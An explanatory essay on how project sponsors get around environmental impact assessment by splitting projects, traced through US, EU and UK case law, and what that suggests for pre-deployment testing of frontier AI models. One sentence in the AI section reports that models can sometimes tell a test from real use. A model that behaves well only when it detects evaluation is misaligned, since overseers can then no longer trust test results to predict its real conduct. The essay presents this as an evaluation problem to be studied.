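# How environmental impact assessment is circumvented, and what that predicts for pre-deployment AI evaluations

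## How environmental assessment and AI model evaluation work

Environmental impact assessment is the study of a project's likely effects on its surroundings before a public authority decides whether to approve it. The United States introduced the practice with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since January 1970, and most countries have since adopted a similar law. A government may still build a dam after reading a competent assessment of what it will do to the river, but it cannot lawfully build the dam without an assessment, which the public can also read.

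Pre-deployment evaluation of AI models is much newer than environmental assessment. Since about 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, or frontier models, have tested them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and have published at least some of the results.

Project sponsors and agencies have had more than fifty years to find ways around impact assessment, and judges have had nearly as long to respond, so the evasion is well documented. AI evaluation has only a short record, but in both fields a party that wants a favorable decision (the proponent) often produces or pays for the evidence used to make it. How much can be learned about AI evaluation from the older record depends on how each system works, especially on who writes the study and who can do something about a bad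 one.

### When NEPA applies

NEPA binds federal agencies and places no direct duty on companies. It applies to "major federal actions", which cover what an agency builds, funds or permits, provided the agency has substantial control over the outcome. Private projects mostly come under it because they need a federal permit. A company that wants to mine federal land, for example, needs federal authorization, and the agency must finish its environmental review before granting it. More than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025).

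An agency does not have to prepare a study in a few situations. Congress may exempt the action, or the agency may have no discretion, in which case a study could change nothing. Another statute may also leave no room for a study. In 1976 the Supreme Court excused an agency that had thirty days to act on land developers' filings, because nobody could have written an environmental study in that time. These exceptions still apply, and amendments in 2023 added versions of them to NEPA. When a project needs several federal approvals over the years, courts decide when the study is due by asking which step would irreversibly commit federal resources, because a study completed after that step can influence little.

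### The three levels of review

An agency considering a major federal action chooses one of three levels of review based on how significant the effects are likely to be.

The lightest form of review is the categorical exclusion, which covers a class of actions that an agency or Congress has declared do not normally have significant environmental effects. *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) gives routine maintenance, signs in national parks and lease renewals as examples. The agency checks that the action fits the class. Under most agencies' procedures, it also checks for extraordinary circumstances that call for a closer look, such as an endangered species on the site. If it finds none, it goes ahead without a study.

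The next step is the environmental assessment (EA), a short study for actions whose effects are uncertain or probably minor. Dobkin's examples are a small visitor center and a bigger parking lot. The review ends if the EA leads to a "finding of no significant impact". If the agency concludes that significant effects are likely, it moves on to the full study. It can instead issue what lawyers call a mitigated finding, by attaching conditions to the project that reduce its effects below the threshold of significance.

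The full study is the environmental impact statement (EIS). Highways, offshore wind farms, gas export terminals and large mines typically need one. The agency announces that it intends to prepare a statement, invites comments, consults other agencies with relevant expertise, describes the project's significant effects and compares feasible alternatives, including not building it. It may issue its decision only after these steps.

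Categorical exclusions, the lightest level of review, account for 95 percent or more of reviews by the usual estimate, while EAs account for about 4 percent and EISs for 1 percent or less. In an actual count from the 2009 economic stimulus program, reproduced by the Congressional Research Service, agencies completed 184,733 of 192,707 reviews with categorical exclusions and 7,133 with EAs, and 841 required an EIS. The choice of level therefore settles most cases before any analysis begins, and an exclusion usually leaves the least documentation to check afterwards. The three levels developed in regulations and agency practice, and they remain legally valid because Congress put them into the statute in 2023.

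### The "hard look", and why it does not decide the outcome

Judges say the agency must take a "hard look" at environmental consequences, a phrase of their own that does not appear in NEPA. Before the agency commits to a course of action, it must gather the relevant information, examine the significant effects, weigh real alternatives and explain its reasoning. It does not have to choose the greener option.

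The leading case on this point is *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had issued a permit for a large ski resort on Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in Washington State that the trial court called "pristine" (opinion text on FindLaw). An appeals court held that the Service had to give the public a complete plan for offsetting the damage. The Supreme Court disagreed, writing that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". It said the Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if its own study had predicted the loss of the entire local mule deer herd.

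The argument for a law that requires an agency to disclose a project's harms, but lets it approve the project even if they would be disastrous, is that having to disclose them affects how the agency decides. Justice Sotomayor, concurring in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), wrote that the law is meant to make the agency consider the consequences before it decides and answer publicly for the harms it chooses to tolerate. Opponents can also use the disclosed facts to fight the project politically, or to sue under a statute that does set limits, such as the Clean Water Act.

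The rule that NEPA dictates only procedure is as firm as ever, but the hard look requirement has weakened. The Congressional Research Service still listed the hard look as the agency's duty in September 2025, but Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion in *Seven County* uses the phrase only in a quotation from the decision he was reversing. He asked instead whether the agency had acted reasonably and explained itself reasonably.

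### How outsiders sue

NEPA gives citizens no general right to sue, and agencies' early reviews were accordingly short, typically under ten pages, as Dobkin notes. In 1971, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit) held in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*, in an opinion by Judge Skelly Wright, that NEPA created duties that courts could enforce. Most suits since then have used the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute under which people harmed by a federal agency's decision can ask a court to set it aside. The changes of 2023 to 2026 left this route open.

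Several rules limit court challenges under NEPA. The decision must be final, so nobody can challenge a draft. The challenger needs a concrete injury to an interest that NEPA protects. Someone who hikes on the affected land can qualify, but a business rival whose only loss is money cannot. A court may refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised while the agency was taking comments. The default deadline for suing is six years, but Congress has cut it to 150 days for some transportation projects. The judge decides the case from the agency's own file, without a jury and usually without new evidence.

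A judge decides whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", which are legal terms for a failure of reasoning. An agency fails this test if it relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of expert opinion. In a 2023 case that the Congressional Research Service cites, the Federal Aviation Administration had estimated construction noise as if only one machine would run at a time. The appeals court called this a fundamental error. The judges did not have to decide how much noise was too much, because the assumption itself was unrealistic. A court would probably still reject a study for that kind of mistake today, since it concerns the project's own effects and judges can identify it without second-guessing experts.

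When an agency loses in court, the usual remedy has been vacatur, which cancels the approval. The court may instead leave the approval in force while the agency corrects the study. The rate of lawsuits doesn't measure how often challengers win or what remedies they get.

Fewer than 1 percent of actions subject to NEPA have gone to court; one analysis of cases from 2001 to 2013 put the rate at about 1 in 450. That figure is misleading on its own because most of these actions are lease renewals and other routine business. A 2023 study by Michael Bennon and David Wilson, also cited by the Congressional Research Service, found litigation over 28 percent of selected major infrastructure projects that needed an EIS. Rates also vary widely by agency. Dobkin cites an estimate that 30.8 percent of EISs at the Forest Service and 1.9 percent at the Department of Energy were litigated, with a median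 duration of 23 months. The sponsor of a large, contested project, unlike the sponsor of a parking lot, therefore has good reason to plan for a lawsuit.

### The European design

European Union law works similarly but uses lists to decide which projects need assessment. Annex I of Directive 2011/92/EU, revised in 2014, names projects that always need one, including oil refineries, motorways and long-distance railways. Annex II names others, such as wind farms and industrial estates, for which each member state decides whether significant effects are likely, either case by case or by setting thresholds. A project below a national threshold may still need an assessment, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that a state may not set thresholds that exempt whole classes of projects that could do significant harm. The developer writes the report and usually pays for it. The authority that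 grants permission must then consult the public, examine the report, reach a reasoned conclusion about the effects and incorporate that conclusion into its decision. Private projects need no equivalent of NEPA's federal connection to be covered, and the mandatory list gives officials less room to choose a lighter review. As under NEPA, the authority may still approve a harmful project.

### NEPA in late 2026

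All three branches of the US government have cut back NEPA since 2023. *What's Left of NEPA?* (Farber, 2026) calls it "dramatically weakened" and says that weakening it further is still a top priority for advocates of faster permitting.

Congress acted first, with amendments that President Biden signed in June 2023. They limit an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually complex project, and give the agency two years to finish it. An EA is limited to 75 pages and one year. But citations and appendices do not count toward the page limits, and an agency can extend the deadline in consultation with the applicant. The two-year deadline was also not a drastic cut by then, since the median EIS completed in 2024 had taken 2.2 years.

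The same amendments let a sponsor prepare the study under the agency's supervision. They also gave sponsors an express right to sue over missed deadlines, though NEPA has never given project opponents an express right to sue. Signal Peak Energy, which wanted to expand a coal mine in Montana, sued under this provision in February 2024. The court found the claim premature because the agency could still meet or extend its deadline, and it refused to let conservation groups join the case as parties. In July 2025 Congress added a fast track in which a sponsor who pays 125 percent of the study's expected cost gets an EA within six months or an EIS within a year.

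The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that NEPA created, then withdrew all of its NEPA regulations. These had bound all agencies since 1978 on the basis of an executive order by President Carter. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, and the Council concluded that without it, it might have no authority to bind other agencies. Its interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), took effect on April 11, 2025. After receiving about 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters, the Council issued a final rule (2026) under the same title on January 8, 2026, with no changes.

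Each agency now follows its own procedures, which many of the large departments rewrote in the summer of 2025. The main loss for the public is the guaranteed chance to comment on a draft EIS. The old regulations required agencies to publish a draft and take comments on it, typically for at least 45 days. NEPA itself requires them only to invite comments when they announce that they will prepare a statement. Some agencies still circulate drafts, but others have stopped. The Council still advises agencies, but its advice is not binding. Harvard Law School's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* describes the Council's guidance of September 29, 2025, under which agencies need to consider only the "proposed action at hand" when they set the scope of a study.

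That wording follows the Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County*. Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network, because producers were trucking the Basin's thick crude out over mountain roads. A new line needs approval from a federal agency, the Surface Transportation Board. The Board issued a draft EIS in October 2020, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and published its final statement in August 2021. The majority opinion puts the final statement at more than 3,600 pages. Justice Sotomayor counted a 600-page report plus appendices and responses to comments, and those 600 pages would still be twice the highest limit under the 2023 counting method.

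The statement dealt at length with wetlands, wildlife and air pollution along the line. It noted, without fully analyzing, the prospect of more drilling in the Basin (upstream) and more refining on the Gulf Coast (downstream). The Board approved the railway in December 2021. Several environmental groups sued, as did Eagle County, Colorado, where trains would carry the oil along the Colorado River. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit vacated the approval, holding that the effects of drilling and refining were reasonably foreseeable and that the Board should have examined them more closely.

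The U.S. Supreme Court reversed on May 29, 2025. All eight participating justices agreed on the result, and five on the reasoning. Kavanaugh wrote that an agency must study the effects of the project under review, even distant ones, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downriver. It does not have to study the effects of a separate project, even if the first project will foreseeably lead to it, because the separate project breaks the chain of legal causation. He gave the example of a housing development that someone might build near a new highway. He added that an agency does not have to analyze effects it has no power to prevent, and that the Board does not regulate wells or refineries.

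The passages on deference matter more for everyday cases. Judges interpret the statutory word "detailed", but the agency decides which details a given EIS needs. The agency also decides which effects are significant, which alternatives are feasible and how far to trace indirect consequences, and courts must accept its choices if they fall "within a broad zone of reasonableness". Even if an EIS is deficient, a court need not overturn the approval unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have refused the project had it studied more. Kavanaugh justified this deference on practical grounds, arguing that fear of lawsuits had driven agencies to write ever longer statements and that opponents had used NEPA to fight wind and solar farms as well as fossil-fuel projects.

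Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds. Railways must carry whatever lawful freight customers bring them, so in her view the Board could not have rejected the line because of what others would do with the oil. On that reasoning, an agency with the power to refuse a project over harms like these would normally have to study them. One member of the Board had dissented in 2021 because he believed the Board had that power. The Board estimated that the extra oil could add emissions equal to 0.04 to 0.1 percent of the world total, and the upper figure is about what Sweden emits.

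Lawyers disagree about how new this deference is. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) left open whether the Court had clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. Glicksman, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, found it odd that the Court suddenly embraced deference when it had just stopped deferring to agencies on the meaning of statutes. The Court's explanation is that interpreting a law and judging facts are different tasks.

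Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, reports that the D.C. Circuit in September 2025 treated *Seven County* as overriding its own 2017 precedent, which had required regulators to estimate the emissions from burning the gas that a new pipeline would carry. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves such pipelines, has relied on the ruling in the same way. Paterson objects that the test is now whether an agency has jurisdiction over an effect rather than whether the effect is foreseeable, so a study can leave out a large and predictable effect because another body regulates its source. The opinion supports this reading, although, as Paterson accepts, an agency may still study such effects if it wants to.

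Further cuts may follow. *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (Jones, 2026) describes a bill, S. 5653, that would tighten review timelines, and quotes critics who fear it would also narrow access to the courts. The Senate passed the bill on November 19, 2026 (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). On November 21 it was before the House and not yet law, according to *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a tracker kept by the advocacy group More Than Just Parks.

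### How a developer evaluates a frontier model

The usual sequence of a model evaluation began as company policy, and legislators have since made parts of it compulsory. It starts with a safety framework, a published document in which the developer states which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Companies revise these documents often. Most set capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that could escape human control or speed up AI research by itself. In OpenAI's April 2025 version, for instance, a model reached the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical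 threat.

Testing begins while the model is still in training and continues on the nearly finished version. Some tests are automated, such as sets of questions about laboratory work, hacking exercises in a sealed-off network, and long programming tasks that the model must complete alone. Others need people. In an uplift study, one group of volunteers attempts a task with the model's help and another without it, and the difference between their results measures how much the model helps. In red-teaming, specialists try to get the model to do things it should refuse.

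A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability to do it, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been prompted badly. Careful evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do. They use a version without its trained refusals, give it tools and let it try many times. Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, as Anthropic and others have reported, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior in real use.

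If the results fall clearly below every threshold, the developer can release the model with ordinary safeguards. The closest equivalent in NEPA is a finding of no significant impact, which also ends the inquiry before the heavier obligations start. If the model reaches a threshold, or the developer cannot rule it out, the framework calls for stronger safeguards. These may include filters that block hazardous answers, closer monitoring of users, or tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Further testing then has to show whether those safeguards hold against people trying to break them.

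Developers often invite outside organizations to evaluate their models. METR, a nonprofit, measures what models can do when they work alone for long periods, and Apollo Research tests them for deception. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test models. The developer and each evaluator generally agree on how much access and time the evaluator gets. The evaluator's findings inform the decision on whether to release the model, but the evaluator has no vote in it.

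The company's own leaders decide whether to release the model. They report the evaluations in a system card, which some developers call a model card and which can run to well over a hundred pages. It usually appears on the day of release, with no earlier draft for the public to comment on. By then the developer may already have been using the model in its own work for some time, a practice known as internal deployment.

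### The AI rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most developed duty to evaluate AI models. Since August 2, 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to a written safety framework and to a report on each such model for the EU's AI Office.

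California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. The report must include a summary of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. Like that law, the act requires published safety plans and reports of serious incidents, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

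No act of Congress requires developers to test a frontier model before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

### The two systems side by side

NEPA appears here as it stands in December 2026. The sharpest differences concern what outsiders can do once the assessment exists.

| | Environmental assessment under NEPA | Evaluation of a frontier model |
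|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | The federal agency that will decide, often with a contractor; since 2023 the sponsor may prepare the study under the agency's supervision | The developer, sometimes with external evaluators it has invited |
| Who pays? | The agency or the project's sponsor; since 2025 a sponsor can pay extra for a faster review | Mainly the developer; governments fund their own testers |
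| Who reviews? | Other agencies with relevant expertise, and a federal judge if someone sues | The developer's leadership; the EU's AI Office for models under the AI Act; outside evaluators within the access they have agreed |
| Who can object? | Anyone can comment when the agency announces an EIS; people with a concrete environmental interest can sue once the decision is final | Anyone can criticize the system card after release; there is no comment period and no general right to challenge an evaluation in court |
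| What happens if the assessment is poor? | A court can send it back or cancel the approval, though cancellation has been less likely since *Seven County* | Often only bad publicity; regulators in the EU and California can act if the developer has breached a legal duty |

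## Splitting a project so that its parts look small

The level of review depends on how much harm a project is likely to do, and that depends on what counts as the project. A company that wants to lay almost 200 miles of new pipe can apply for one large project or for four smaller ones. If officials study each of the four alone, every one may look harmless. American lawyers call this segmentation, and Europeans call it project splitting or salami-slicing. In the leading modern case, *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit wrote that an agency breaks the law if it reviews related actions separately and so fails to address their "true scope and impact".

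A sponsor can gain from splitting a project in three ways. First, it can keep each part below the size that triggers an assessment. If the law requires a study for peat extraction on 50 hectares or more, three adjoining sites of 40 hectares each need none. Second, where no fixed size applies, it can obtain a short study of each part. Each study may correctly find that its part does little damage, while nobody adds up the total. Third, it can choose which part to build first. A road into an untouched forest may do modest harm by itself, but once it is built, leaving the forest without a road is no longer an option in a later study of the logging.

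A project built in stages for honest reasons can look the same as one split to avoid review. Cities extend subways when they have raised the money, and pipeline companies add capacity when customers ask for it. NEPA has never required agencies to study projects that nobody has proposed, and a study of a stage without a design would be mostly guesswork. Judges have therefore asked whether the first stage was worth building without the later ones, and whether the later ones were already foreseeable when the agency made its decision. None of their tests requires proof that anyone meant to evade the law.

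### The American tests

From 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations required agencies to study "connected actions" together. Actions were connected if one triggered another, if one could not proceed without another, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them. Hapke (1985) noted that *Thomas v. Peterson*, a dispute over a gravel logging road, was the first case in which an appeals court interpreted this rule.

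*Thomas v. Peterson* (Ninth Circuit, 1985) concerned a planned road into the Jersey Jack area of an Idaho national forest. The area lies between two protected wildernesses and inside a recovery corridor for the endangered gray wolf. In February 1981, the Forest Service completed an EA on the road alone and found no significant impact. It then approved two timber sales that would use the road, in November 1981 and June 1982, each with its own EA and finding of no significant impact. It had also prepared an EA for a third sale before the case began. No document considered the road and the sales together. The trial judge accepted this, reasoning that a combined study "would require needless speculation".

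The appeals court disagreed, because the road and the sales depended on each other. A case summary of *Thomas v. Peterson* by an association of transportation officials quotes the finding that the sales "cannot proceed without the road" and that the Service would not have built the road without the expected sales. The Service's own regional forester had made the same point in a letter. The Service had also counted the timber as a benefit when it weighed the road's costs, which made it hard to argue that the logging was too speculative to study. The judges required a single EIS on the combined effects before the Service could approve the road, so the Service could still decide not to build it.

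Highway and transit cases produced a second set of tests. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit allowed a city that had abandoned plans for a longer subway line to assess a short one by itself. The judges asked whether the segment had sensible end points ("logical termini") and substantial independent utility, whether it left alternatives open, and whether it avoided irretrievably committing federal money to closely related projects. In the same year the court let Maryland widen about sixteen miles of a busy interstate near Washington without a joint study of the interstate and its connecting roads. The judges reasoned that every stretch of a road network helps traffic on the others, and that if this were enough to require a joint study, no road would ever have independent utility.

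### Four upgrades on one line

*Delaware Riverkeeper* applied both sets of tests to a pipeline. Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company owned the 300 Line, which carries gas from western Pennsylvania to New Jersey. The line's eastern half was almost entirely 24-inch pipe from the 1950s. Between 2010 and 2013 the company laid 30-inch pipe alongside the old pipe and connected the two. It asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for permission in four separate applications. The lawsuit concerned the third, called the Northeast Project.

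| Project | New pipe | Status while FERC reviewed the Northeast Project (March 2011 to May 2012) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Line Project | About 130 miles, in eight sections | Approved in May 2010; under construction until November 2011 |
| Northeast Supply Diversification Project | 6.8 miles | Application pending for the first six months |
| Northeast Project | 40 miles, in five sections | Under review; EA issued in November 2011 |
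| MPP Project | 7.9 miles, filling the last gap | Application pending for the final six months |

FERC's EA on the Northeast Project recommended a finding of no significant impact and did not analyze any of the other three projects in depth. The environmental groups that sued put the permanent forest loss from all four projects at 628 acres. They attributed 265 acres of cleared forest to the Northeast Project, so the EA covered less than half of the total. Local conservation officials and residents had raised this problem before FERC decided, and Pennsylvania's forestry bureau had urged FERC to evaluate the whole corridor.

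FERC's lawyers defended the dividing points by arguing that "one terminus was no more logical than another". The D.C. Circuit replied that by this reasoning FERC could have approved the line in one-foot sections. The Maryland highway case did not help FERC, because drivers join and leave a highway along the way, whereas gas entered this stretch at one end and passed through every new section before it left.

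FERC argued that the projects had independent utility because the company had signed separate shipping contracts for the capacity each one added. The judges were not persuaded, since FERC requires such contracts from every applicant and a company could sign them even for hundred-yard sections of pipe. They looked instead at the company's own pricing. The first project had added 350,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is roughly 1,000 cubic feet of gas) with 130 miles of pipe. The Northeast Project added 636,000 with only 40 miles, because it built on the first. The company had told FERC this when it asked to combine the two projects' costs in its rates, and an earlier customer contract had provided for a price adjustment if there was a cheap follow-up project. The judges concluded that the Northeast Project was useful but did not have independent utility.

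The court gave timing a good deal of weight, and said that a gap of ten years between the first project and the third would have supported FERC. The company argued that it had not known at the outset that it was starting a complete overhaul. The judges replied, "That may be so," but looked at what FERC knew by the time it reviewed the third application. The rule therefore applies even to a sponsor whose plans grew along the way, provided the agency can see the whole project before it decides.

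The victory had limited practical effect, because by the time the court sent the case back to FERC for further study, several of the projects were finished and the trees along the route were gone. Judge Brown, who would have decided the case only on the missing analysis of cumulative effects, observed that the segmentation ruling could now produce only a fuller analysis of those effects.

### How far the American rule has shrunk

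The court in *Delaware Riverkeeper* treated the connected-actions regulation as governing, but the Council withdrew it in 2025 along with the rest of its NEPA regulations. The regulation still matters in lawsuits over older approvals, where courts may apply the regulations in force when the agency made its decision. Challengers to a new approval have to rely on the statute, any rules on related projects in the agency's own procedures, and the general ban on arbitrary reasoning.

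In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court read NEPA itself to require joint study of proposals that are pending before an agency at the same time and will have cumulative effects on a region. The Court has not overruled that decision. In *Seven County*, it told judges to defer to agencies on the scope of a study, but left some room for segmentation claims. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Decision in Seven County* points to a passage on projects that are "interrelated and close in time and place", such as a ski resort and the housing built next door at the same time, and advises sponsors to keep watching for such claims. The agency still decides the scope of the study in these cases.

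Two rulings on gas pipelines from the second half of 2025 show how the D.C. Circuit now reads the law. One, *Sierra Club and Public Citizen v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), decided on August 1, concerned the Saguaro pipeline. The pipeline was planned to run 157 miles across West Texas and then under the Rio Grande into Mexico. FERC reviewed only the last 1,000 feet, wrote an environmental assessment (EA) and found minimal effects.

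The judges first held that FERC had legal power over the whole pipeline, because all of it served exports, but could leave the Texas portion to the state regulator. FERC had done this for three decades, and in the earlier decisions it cited, it had regulated only the first 703 to 1,400 feet from the border. The judges then held that because FERC had reasonably declined to regulate the 157 miles, it could reasonably treat them as outside the project for NEPA purposes. The challengers had already dropped their claim that the longer pipeline's effects were indirect effects of the border crossing, because they accepted that it could not succeed after *Seven County*.

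The first step makes this ruling broader than *Seven County*. The railway board in that case had no power over oil wells or refineries. FERC had power over the Texas pipeline but chose not to use it, which took the pipeline out of the study. An agency with similar discretion can shrink a review by choosing to regulate less of a project.

The challengers also argued that the company was calling the line "intrastate" only to avoid federal review and would switch to interstate gas after building it. The company's side said it was "commonplace" for pipeline builders to start with gas from one state and add interstate service later. The judges found that FERC could rely on the company's certified statement that it would start with only Texas gas, and they left open what FERC should do if the company's plans changed. FERC could reconsider the line's status then, but the pipeline would already be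 built.

The D.C. Circuit issued the second ruling, *Sierra Club v. FERC*, on September 30, 2025, and it dealt directly with connected actions. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, was replacing a coal-fired unit with a gas turbine, and a 32-mile pipeline would supply the gas. FERC wrote a 576-page EIS on the pipeline. The Sierra Club argued that one EIS should cover both the pipeline and the power plant. It had a good argument under the old test, since the pipeline existed to serve the plant and TVA had promised to buy all of the pipeline's capacity for twenty years.

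Judge Walker gave two reasons for rejecting the argument that the plant and the pipeline needed a joint statement. First, under *Seven County*, the statute itself limits the study of projects outside an agency's authority, and a regulation written under the statute could not demand more. Since FERC does not regulate power plants, the plant and the pipeline were not connected actions. Second, any error would have been harmless, because TVA had studied the two together in its 1,662-page EIS, FERC had referred to that study, and the Sierra Club could not name any information that a joint statement would add.

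The third judge on the panel, Judge Pillard, accepted the harmless-error reasoning. She did not join the holding that connected actions stop at the limits of an agency's authority, or the closing passage, which declares that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", or at least should be. The holding therefore had two votes out of three, but it is still precedent in the court that hears many of the challenges to federal energy approvals. The harmless-error reasoning is easier to defend, because in this case somebody had studied the whole project.

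On its facts, *Delaware Riverkeeper* appears to survive both rulings, since FERC regulated all four upgrades and had chosen to review each of them, but a decision by another court, the Fifth Circuit (2025), on October 28 makes that doubtful. In that case, Gas Transmission Northwest had replaced aging compressors on its pipeline for $251 million under a rule for replacing old equipment. The company then sought approval for an expansion that would lift limits on how hard the new compressors could run. FERC's EIS on the expansion left out the replacements and found almost no significant effects, since the remaining work would take place at or beside existing compressor stations.

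FERC had authority over both steps, and the second used part of the power that the first had installed. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reports that the court nevertheless accepted FERC's view that they were "separate, independent projects". The expansion had been running since the end of 2024 (Troutman Energy Report, *Fifth Circuit Rejects Pipeline's and Challengers' Petitions for Review of FERC Order*, 2025), so a ruling for the challengers would again have come late.

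Danko and colleagues counted four segmentation claims among the federal appeals courts' NEPA decisions of 2025, and the agencies won all four. The Ninth Circuit did fault a Forest Service EA that year, before *Seven County*, for ignoring the cumulative effects of a neighboring restoration project. Such challenges are now harder too, because the withdrawn regulations also contained the duty to study cumulative effects. Split projects usually get EAs, and Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit considers deference even stronger for an EA than for an EIS.

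A client note on American Legal Blogger about the August ruling advises that companies can improve their chances of a limited NEPA review by asking FERC to approve only some portions of a project, if FERC could reasonably decline to regulate the rest. Dividing a project this way to narrow the study is lawful. The note adds that it works for pipelines near the border but not for interstate lines, where FERC cannot decline to regulate some of the portions.

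### Europe and Britain

In Europe, disputes over splitting projects usually start from a size threshold. Ireland had exempted peat extraction below 50 hectares from assessment, and other rural projects below set sizes. When the European Commission sued, it pointed out that no peat project had ever been assessed, even though machines had greatly intensified the cutting and bogs were disappearing. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, 1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by considering only the size of projects and ignoring their location and the combined effect of many small projects. The court added that splitting projects must not defeat the purpose of the law.

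The Court repeated this in *Ecologistas en Acción* (C-142/07, 2008), which concerned the rebuilding of Madrid's inner ring road as a series of separate projects. National authorities must not leave every part unassessed if the parts together are likely to have significant effects. Both rulings still stand, unaffected by the American changes. The European duty also applies when no single authority has power over every part, so an argument like FERC's in the September case would carry less weight.

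The European rule lets a developer divide a project if somebody assesses the combined effects. In a 2022 case from Puglia, Italy, a company had applied to prospect for oil and gas in four adjoining areas of seabed, each just under the 750 square kilometers that Italian law allowed for one permit. The Court of Justice allowed this provided that the authorities considered the cumulative effects. *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic* (Pouikli and Tsakalogianni, 2022) uses this case and Greek ones to propose criteria that would create a presumption of splitting, which the developer could rebut. Such a presumption would spare challengers much of the work that the groups in *Delaware Riverkeeper* had to do with pricing documents.

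British courts apply the same principle but leave the judgment to the local planning authority unless it was irrational or made a legal error. Lawrence's *When two become one* sets out the factors that the High Court listed in a 2019 case about up to 370 homes in Canterbury: whether the sites have a common owner or promoter, whether the authority decided the applications together, and whether each part can function without the other and is justified on its own merits. The Canterbury homes and the development next door counted as two projects.

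In *Larkfleet* (Court of Appeal, 2015), a builder challenged permission for a relief road south of Grantham that would also help a rival build houses on nearby land. Hawkins reports that the court accepted the council's view that the road and the houses were connected but independent enough to be separate projects. The road's own assessment had considered the effects of the housing, so treating them separately hid very little.

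In *Ashchurch* (2023), Tewkesbury's council had approved a bridge over a railway in open fields. The bridge would serve a large housing development and had no real use without it, but nobody had yet sought permission for the houses. The council counted the benefits of the future housing in favor of the bridge, told its planning committee to leave out the harms, and required no environmental assessment. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission. It held that the council could not count the benefits of the housing without the harms, and that it had never properly considered whether the bridge was part of a larger project, which it had to do even without an application for the houses. The case closely resembles that of the logging road in Idaho, and the British judges reached much the same answer 38 years later.

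### How common splitting is

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often developers split projects. *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment* (Enríquez de Salamanca, 2016) reviewed legislation, case law and practice, with a focus on Spain, and concluded that splitting is much more common than people generally accept. It also found that avoiding an assessment altogether is only one of several reasons for splitting. It recommends examining projects case by case instead of relying on thresholds, and forbidding developers to leave out parts of a project once an assessment is under way. *Examining 'salami-slicing' in environmental impact assessment* (Ghirxi, 2023) drew on interviews with ten officials, consultants, developers and campaigners in Malta. The interviews suggested that developers' resistance to assessment, political influence and weak public participation allow splitting.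 They help explain how splitting happens in a small country, but ten interviews are too few to estimate its frequency.

Court statistics are even less useful for judging how often projects are split. Four appeals in a year in the United States are only the disputes that somebody noticed, could afford to bring and pursued to the end. When splitting succeeds, the parts are filed as separate small projects, and no judge reviews them together.

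Statisticians could look for avoidance by checking whether projects bunch just below a threshold. Few such counts exist for environmental assessment, but British solar farms provide a related example. For years, many developers sized their solar farms at 49.9 megawatts, because at 50 megawatts the decision moved from the local council to a national minister. That limit, which the government has since raised, only determined who decided, so a large solar farm below it could still need an environmental assessment. But the pattern shows that developers design projects around a legal threshold when crossing it is expensive.

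### Small steps between AI models

AI developers usually keep changing a model after they release it. They train it further, sell specialized versions, and connect it to web browsers, code tools and other programs so that it can act as an agent. Each change may be too small to require a new evaluation, even if together the changes make the product very different from the model that the evaluators tested.

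An EA for a pipeline measures what that project adds, so four separate EAs can miss the total impact even if all four are accurate. A capability test instead measures what the current model can do, including everything it gained from earlier updates, so a single full evaluation covers all the small steps before it. Splitting therefore helps a developer only while it postpones that evaluation, and the critical part of any rule is what triggers the next one.

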